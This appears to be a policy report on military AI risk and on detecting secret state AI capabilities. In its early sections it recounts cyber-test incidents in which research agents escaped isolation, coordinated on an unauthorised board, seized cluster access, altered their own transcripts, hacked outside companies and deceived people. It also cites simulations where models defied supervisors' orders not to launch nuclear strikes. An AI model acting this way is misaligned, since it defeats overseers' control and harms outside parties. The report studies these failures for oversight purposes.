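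Simulations give some reason to worry about how a model would use weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that tested 12 language models. The models deceived people without being told to, and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not solve the problem. The scenarios were text, and a model may behave differently with a real launcher than in a written story about missiles, so the July incidents on real networks are stronger evidence.

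### Cyber skill as a means of escape

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to reach each other and the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI attributes most of this activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

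The agents' tendency to exceed their task was at least partly learned. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing systems outside the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training reinforced them. Hard tasks made this worse. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up. Many already had the right answer by cheating, but kept hacking for days without improving their scores because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer.

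In early July, OpenAI's engineers responded to an outage by rebuilding the service that the agents were using as a message board, which erased the messages. This would have stopped a simpler program, but the agents had built another message board by 8 July. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and TechCentral.ie reports that they found ways to alter or delete their own transcripts. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), agents often recognised that hacking real companies was unrelated to their assignment, but most of the agents that recognised this continued. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that alerted it.

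OpenAI regained control after a security alert on 19 July led it to stop the tests, and it later quarantined the research model's weights. By the strict definition this was not a full loss of control, because the operators could stop the agents once they understood what was happening. They took nearly ten weeks to understand it, counting from the first message on 12 May. An internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what it meant.

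Some of those involved took a more favourable view of the agents' behaviour. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. Axios describes an agent that refrained from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", though it went on using its access. Such restraint affects how much harm agents would do, but it matters less for control, which requires only that they stop where their operators want them to. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the breach as much a failure of alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions) as of security.

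Later that month, agents also exceeded their task in a test at Britain's AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived real people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

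Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would go out of bounds elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions in public that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything to reach their targets. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Errors in the set-up led some agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise within the rules, but others behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

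Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The behavior predates July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had documented 44 incidents by May in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed models and information to METR's review.

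None of these incidents is publicly known to have involved a secret state system. They show that general models with cyber tools can meet all three conditions for a while, in tests that loosened the usual restrictions. An intelligence service might make the problem worse by training an AI agent on records of successful intrusions. Good intruders keep trying when blocked, stay hidden and cover their tracks. The agent would learn to avoid the defenders' monitoring, and the agency's own monitoring of the agent may rely on the same signals. Nobody has publicly shown that such training would carry over to an agent's behaviour towards its operators. However, OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began when models generalised from training in authorised teamwork, which would mean that learned tendencies can spread beyond the tasks that produced them.

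### Patriot batteries in 2003

Systems far simpler than these can act in ways nobody intended when they interact with each other and their crews in unfamiliar conditions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air and missile defence batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side. According to FlightGlobal (2004), they destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar after the Patriot system had targeted the plane.

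The Patriot's software mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at them. The aircraft did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, and the track met all the criteria for a hostile missile. The crew fired in self-defence, within the rules of engagement. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, a British board of inquiry blamed several factors, including the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and the broad criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile.

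The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Both would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each of the roughly 60 batteries had encountered each sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters, and two mistaken launches would be an error rate below one in a million. SKYNET's search for couriers had the same base-rate problem.

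The Patriot had no learned goal and did not resist anyone, and its crew could have held fire. The deaths came from an unplanned combination of a failed aircraft identification signal, broad criteria in the software, and a crew that had learned to believe the screen. The board adds that batteries had poor links to other air-defence systems and could be "very much alone". It also warns that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes.

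The F-16 incident is the closest to escalation, because two systems on the same side each treated the other as an enemy. If they had belonged to rival countries that were not yet at war, each government might have believed that the other had attacked first. A learning jammer and an adaptive radar could go through many more rounds of action and reaction before a person understood the first. No publicly known incident of this kind has involved learning systems, so the Patriot case shows how such an escalation could start but is little evidence of how often it would happen.

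### Language models in simulated crises

Governments could also escalate a conflict on a model's advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a model can influence those people through the assessments and options it gives them.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by experts. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate, and the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers, from CSIS and Scale AI, varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added statements that the state's survival was at risk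 and that a nuclear strike was possible. They shuffled the options and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses across all the scenarios.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2% of any model's responses. Choosing randomly among the five options would produce one of the two nuclear options 40% of the time and nuclear use 20% of the time, so every model recommended them far less often than chance.

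Inconsistency was a bigger problem. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore get very different advice. The models also chose nuclear options 31% of the time on average when they advised North Korea, compared with about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

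The study has no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so it can't show whether the models are more warlike than officials would be. A single multiple-choice question also leaves out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses to questions about escalation. All the questions were in English, and a military system with its own instructions, documents and tools might behave differently from the plain models tested.

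Longer simulations have produced more violence. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of the games. Depending on the model, players used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 64 to 86% of their games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

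Payne's results differ from the other study's partly because they count games instead of single answers. A player with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns. The rest of the difference probably comes from the setting, since Payne's players could lose and 12 of the 21 games had deadlines. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the sample is small and different crises had different deadlines.

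Payne also built accidents into the game. The simulation had a small chance of replacing a player's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned GPT-5.2's already extreme choice into all-out war. Rules like these exaggerate how often accidents lead to nuclear war, but they illustrate how little room for error remains once both sides have escalated that far.

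### Which danger each capability mainly raises

These simulations used only commercial models, so the danger does not depend on a state being ahead. A lead would add to the danger if the advice relied on a secret capability whose extent the other side had to guess. The table lists one main danger for each of the earlier domains, although most raise more than one.

| Domain | Main danger | Why |
|---|---|---|
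| Object detection in drone video | Escalation | It speeds up strikes, and a false detection near a border could start a fight |
| Submarine detection | Escalation | A state that fears losing its retaliatory force has a reason to strike first |
| Radar jamming | Escalation | An air-defence crew that suddenly loses its picture may assume an attack has begun |
| Cyber operations | Loss of control | The agent is a general model, and its skill can defeat the systems that contain it |
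| Signals intelligence | Misuse | It lets a few officials monitor and pressure a whole population |
| Influence operations | Misuse | The operators intend the deception |
| Target selection | Misuse | Commanders decide how many errors to accept and how carefully to check |
| Autonomous flight | Escalation | Aircraft can respond to each other faster than people can intervene |

Some of these entries are debatable. An army that uses target-selection software within the laws of war would object to the word misuse, though its errors could still kill many people. Cyber operations could also be listed under misuse, since a state may order an attack on a hospital's network and the system may carry it out as instructed. They are under loss of control because they are the only domain in the table that combines a general model with a skill it could use against its own containment. Influence operations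 would move to escalation if a forged order reached a commander during a crisis.

### Testing behind closed doors

Outsiders know about the July incidents because OpenAI and AISI chose to publish them, but even then outsiders had limited access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted them to the week of the attack, although the agents' activity had gone on for about two months. Wijk said that the AI models they used to analyse the agents' transcripts were "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' reasoning. Outsiders would get even less access to a classified cyber agent, so the public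 might never learn of an incident, and other developers could not learn from it.

Militaries do their own testing, which is in some ways more thorough than a software company's. They fire weapons on instrumented ranges, put safety pilots in experimental aircraft and hold formal inquiries after accidents. British ministers published a summary of the Tornado inquiry 14 months after the aircraft was lost. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, but its public summary lists the main faults.

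The same summary shows that testing alone isn't enough. The identification system that performed badly in Iraq had already done badly in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

Weapons testing works best when a system behaves the same way on the test range and in war. A jammer that learns in flight may behave differently after a week of operations than it did in its final test. A general agent may also act differently when it concludes that it is being tested. Testers would need to run such agents repeatedly in realistic networks and observe what they do when a task is impossible.

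A government can do this in secret by using cleared staff. AISI is part of the British government, and it contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. But testers inside a government need some independence from the people who want to use the system. The American task force on running frontier models on top-secret networks comes mainly from Cyber Command and the NSA, the two organisations with the most to gain from using the models.

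## Detecting a classified lead from outside government

An agency that tests its AI in secret can also keep the results secret, so outsiders have to infer a lead from indirect evidence in budgets, patents, journals, speeches and captured equipment. Most of this evidence also turns up when there is no lead. The value of each piece depends on how much more often it appears when there is a lead than when there isn't.

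### How much one sign is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain air force can jam radars it has never encountered. The analyst then notices a sign, such as a burst of hiring, that would appear 60% of the time if the air force had this lead and 20% of the time if it didn't. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a real lead, and 60 of those would show the sign. So would 180 of the 900 cases without a lead. The sign would therefore appear 240 times and be right 60 times, which raises the probability to 25%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

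P(lead, given the sign) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.25

If the analyst looks for the sign and doesn't find it, 40 of the remaining 760 cases involve a lead, so the probability falls to about 5%.

When the sign appears, its effect on the odds of a lead depends only on the ratio between the two rates. Here the ratio is three to one, so the odds triple from 1:9 (10%) to 3:9 (25%). Two more independent signs of the same strength would raise them to 27:9 (75%). But signs are often not independent. A contractor's press release can lead to a news story, a senator's question and a think-tank report, and an analyst who counted those three as independent signs would estimate 75% when the evidence supports only 25%.

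The rates are guesses. Measuring them would require lists of past secret leads and failed secret programmes, which agencies don't publish.

### Budgets and solicitations

Budget documents and solicitations (public requests for bids) can appear years before a system works. They show what an armed force wants and roughly what it will pay. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), says the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems for 2026. That sum includes a lot of hardware that isn't AI and leaves out AI in other surveillance and weapons systems. Pentagon intelligence organisations may also classify some or all of their AI spending.

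Contract databases have similar gaps. Toh and Ayoub write that the databases give basic facts about each transaction but little about its purpose or progress, and that they omit classified contracts. If a purchase went through a reseller, the record may not show who developed the technology. Between 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon removed records of contracts for drone and satellite surveillance and for an intelligence-sharing system. A removal could be a sign of something sensitive, but only someone who had saved the earlier record would notice it.

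Spending is a poor measure of capability. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets that would use AI to help soldiers in combat, but the Army still had no effective prototype in March 2026. By 2023 the programme had cost around $1.5 billion, and a congressman revealed that most soldiers who used the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. An outsider could reasonably have mistaken the size of the contract for evidence of a breakthrough. A real lead can also cost almost nothing, as Cocks's encryption method did.

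Programme descriptions have the same weakness. DARPA's page for ARC, its radar-jamming programme, gives the goal of countering "new, unknown and adaptive radars in real-time in the field" but no results. DARPA would have had reason to publish the same goal whether ARC later succeeded, failed or continued in secret, so the page is good evidence of DARPA's intent but almost none of ARC's performance.

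### Patents and job advertisements

Patents contain more technical detail. *Radar electronic countermeasures without a threat database* describes a system that would run the whole learning loop in real time, from sorting pulses to adjusting the jamming according to its effect. One claim covers recognising a known radar in a war reserve mode, which suggests the inventors considered this an important problem. The patent describes adapting jamming this way as "a capability that does not exist today". None of its 16 claims gives a success rate.

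A patent is evidence that someone had a detailed design and thought it worth protecting. It doesn't show that they built the invention, because applicants must explain how to make it but don't have to make it first. American patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing. However, the government can order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and a company can choose not to file, so the most sensitive designs are the least likely to be published.

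Job advertisements can be quicker still, because an employer has to recruit a team before it builds anything. Suppose an employer advertises for a machine-learning engineer with a top-secret clearance and experience of radar signals, to work next to a particular test range. The advertisement would reveal the employer, the subject and the place, but not whether the engineer will develop a new jammer or maintain an old one. Contractors also sometimes advertise posts for contracts they haven't yet won, and an agency can avoid advertising by transferring people who already have clearances.

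### Papers that stop appearing

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. They reported this in the American journal Physical Review, but no American responded. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes the Soviet scientist Igor Golovin as saying that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

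By 1942 Flyorov was a lieutenant in the air force. When he got hold of recent foreign journals, he found that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. Kurchatov did not reply, so Flyorov wrote to Stalin that April. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

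Flyorov was right about the United States and Britain three years before the first atomic explosion, so missing papers can be a very early sign. But he often gets too much credit. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence sources had reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, months before his letter. Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and the Wilson Center, an American research institute, says that both his scientists and intelligence reports had prompted him. The journals and the spies were independent sources, so together they justified much more confidence than either did alone.

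The same method worked less well for Germany, where Flyorov had also noticed a lack of papers on fission. In 1945 he went there on a Soviet mission to study the German bomb project, and the mission found that the project had not advanced far. The missing papers showed that the Germans were keeping secrets, but not whether they were making progress.

The missing fission papers also had possible innocent explanations. Ptak points out that the Soviet Union's 1939 pact with Hitler gave Americans a good reason not to share nuclear research with Soviet scientists. War also moves physicists to other work and delays journals. Suppose fission papers would disappear 90% of the time if there were a bomb project and 30% of the time in a big war without one. The ratio is again three to one, so a 10% suspicion would rise to 25%.

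A lack of papers on training large language models is weak evidence of secret government work, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. It would be a better sign if several specialists in an obscure military subject, such as jammers that learn, stopped publishing at about the same time. But a research group that publishes an average of three papers a year at random times will publish none in about 5% of years. Someone who watches 200 such groups should therefore expect about ten to publish nothing each year by chance, and others will stop because a company hired their best people.

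### Contractors, legislators and officials

Contractors want to sell their systems and often describe them before they are ready. Toh and Ayoub report that AI-powered drones American start-ups sent to Ukraine had trouble flying as far as advertised or carrying enough cargo, and that jamming disrupted their software. Test results are better evidence than announcements, but outsiders see far fewer of them. In 2021 the Air Force found that a target-recognition system correctly detected missile threats only 25% of the time when it received footage from an unfamiliar angle.

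Officials who repeat a contractor's claim may not know much more than the public does. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, reviewed how well contractors were following its guidelines for responsible AI. It found that contractors tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check. Contractors' statements are also a poor guide to the best systems, because a company with a working classified product is usually not allowed to discuss it.

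Legislators can learn of such products in secret briefings and sometimes talk about them within weeks. They may be repeating something they only heard in conversation, as Senator Warner was when he described the test of Mythos on classified networks. Elections can also influence what they say. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, ran for president in 1960 partly on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead.

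Officials may exaggerate a capability to deter an enemy, win funding or justify money already spent. They may conceal one so that an enemy doesn't prepare for it, or conceal a failure to avoid embarrassment. Even a change in what they say can be hard to interpret. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the senior review that its rules require for some autonomous weapons. In 2023 it declined to confirm whether this was still true. A weapon might have gone through the review since 2019, or the department might have become more careful with journalists. The 2019 statement also left open whether the Pentagon had autonomous weapons, because the rules exempt some of them from the review.

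An admission against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than a favourable press release. In September 2025, for example, an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in the security of an AI-enabled communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors. The Army says it fixed the problems immediately. The memo exposed a weakness, though, and officials have few reasons to write so candidly about a secret success and let the document become public.

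### Leaks, captured malware and wreckage

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put NSA hacking tools on public websites. The first batch exploited flaws in products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet, Reuters (2016) reported. In April 2017 the group released more, including EternalBlue, which broke into Windows computers. The NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald. Early versions often crashed the targeted computers, and a senior supervisor had to approve each target.

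Unlike a patent, a leaked tool lets outsiders test its performance themselves. In May 2017, criminals showed that EternalBlue, a leaked NSA tool, worked by using it to spread WannaCry, malware that encrypted data on hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had already warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft had issued a fix in March. Outsiders therefore got excellent evidence of the capability when the NSA's lead was already disappearing, more than five years after the agency began using the tool.

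A leak can also give a misleading picture of an agency's whole arsenal, because the leaker decides what to release. It isn't clear how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools. Reuters reported that investigators were focusing on a theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left them on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. Former officials told the Washington Post that the tools were identical to ones a contractor, Harold Martin, had taken. If the Shadow Brokers had only what one person left behind or took home, the NSA could have had better tools elsewhere.

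A leaked AI model would be just as easy to test, but a system lead would be hard to recognise from stolen software alone.

Investigators can also find working exploits in malware they catch in use, but this evidence too tends to come late. Flame's forged certificate was more than two years old when researchers discovered it. Captured malware also overrepresents careless operators. It contains the exploit but not any model that may have found the flaw, and a person could have written the same code. A better sign of an AI lead would be one group using dozens of unrelated zero-days within a few months, though a rich agency could have bought them.

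Battlefield debris can provide evidence within days. If a drone comes down with its computer intact, engineers can identify the chips and might recover the model and run it on new video. But the drone may be an old version, or may have crashed because its software was bad. Designers can also encrypt the weights or make the computer erase them. Debris is even less useful for detecting AI target selection, because a bomb crater doesn't show whether an analyst or a program like Lavender proposed the target.

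### Why silence is weak evidence

In the first example, not finding the sign halved the probability of a lead, but only because a real lead would have produced the sign 60% of the time. Secret programmes try to keep such rates low. The table applies the same 10% starting probability to three signs, using invented rates.

| Sign | Appears if there is a lead | Appears if there is none | Probability if it appears | Probability if it doesn't |
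|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of hiring | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Public solicitation | 50% | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Leak of a working tool | 5% | 0.1% | 85% | 9.6% |

A leak is convincing evidence of a secret lead, but nearly all such leads go unleaked in any given year, so the absence of a leak is hardly reassuring. Generous and colleagues write that the absence of public disclosures about discoveries that could threaten security "should not provide comfort", because other countries would try to hide such discoveries.

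Open publications can fail to reveal a secret weapons program, as American planners learned in 1949. They had assumed that the Soviet Union was about a decade away from a usable nuclear weapon, but the first Soviet test came at least five years earlier than expected, according to the foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001). Soviet books and articles on nuclear energy had discussed theory and peaceful uses but avoided weapons. American aircraft detected fallout within days of the explosion, but a secret test of an AI model leaves no such evidence.

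### Computing power and electricity

Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than a leaflet-sized solicitation or a single paper, because it requires a great many chips and a lot of electricity. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a state wants to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the revoked US executive order. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 20,000 chips would need almost five months. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would use about 28 megawatts, enough for more than 20,000 American homes. Satellite images, chip sales and electricity records could all help reveal such a site.

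Now suppose that an agency downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of intercepts. This takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations, about 240,000 times fewer. Thirty-two of the same chips would finish in about nine hours, using about as much power as one fast charger for electric cars. An outside observer couldn't distinguish this from the agency's ordinary computing using electricity records. Training an object detector for a drone could take much less computation.

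Monitoring chips and power would still help rule out a secret frontier model. It could also show that an agency was running AI on a huge scale, but not whether the agency was using it to look for weaknesses in codes or to forecast the weather. Some searches for weaknesses don't even need much computing power. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI can take a few minutes and a few hundred dollars to generate and test a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers. Most or all of those algorithms would fail, but a successful one would threaten RSA encryption, and the search would use too little electricity for power monitoring to detect.

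### Disclosure, oversight and inspection

Outsiders could ask governments to disclose more instead of relying on indirect signs. A 2024 US national security memorandum requires agencies to keep inventories of their "high-impact" AI uses, but it does not require them to share the inventories with Congress or the public. Toh and Ayoub want agencies to publish unclassified summaries of these systems, with links to procurement records and an explanation of how the agencies managed the risks.

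A summary could also inform enemies. If the Air Force announced that it could jam unfamiliar radars, its rivals would start changing their radars or tactics. Toh and Ayoub accept that some information is too sensitive to release. But a summary vague enough to be safe, such as "AI for electronic warfare", would apply equally to a failed experiment and a world-leading jammer.

The dispute over software flaws is similar. The Daily Herald reports that Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, a former director, said about 90% of discovered flaws go to the companies that make the software. Even if that is accurate, the agency could be keeping the most powerful 10%, and it kept the flaw behind EternalBlue for years.

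Legislators could get details that the public can't. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell the congressional defence committees when it waives its rules on autonomous weapons, and a bill from Senator Peter Welch, the AWARE Act, would require annual risk assessments. Toh and Ayoub also want Congress to hire more of its own technical experts, since it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment and now relies on industry for much of its advice. They concede that Congress has few incentives to challenge the executive on secret operations. A committee that discovered a lead might be unable to tell anyone. A risk assessment also wouldn't necessarily reveal a lead, because that requires comparing the system with the best civilian one, though Congress could ask for that comparison.

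Independent testing would supply the missing performance figures. The Pentagon's operational testing office oversees 268 weapons systems and publishes unclassified annual reports, but Hegseth halved its staff. Toh and Ayoub want to expand the office and have it test more AI. Hegseth already considers the process of buying new weapons "unacceptably slow", and more testing could slow it further. The office also concentrates on major weapons, so it might never examine a small model on an intelligence agency's server.

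Inspection between rival states would be harder. Nuclear inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but a state can copy a model in minutes and keep the copy somewhere else. To protect the weights, inspectors could bring their own test questions and see only the scores. The inspected state could still have them test an older model, and the questions would reveal what the inspecting state was worried about.

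Generous and colleagues propose that America's national laboratories run their own large-scale AI searches for threatening discoveries. They argue that the country's own research used to give it a good idea of what others could do, but that AI may find things no human team would have considered. If the laboratories found a cheap way to locate submarines, the government would have good reason to suspect that a rival had found it too, but it wouldn't know. The laboratories would also have created the hazardous capability they were looking for, and would probably classify it.
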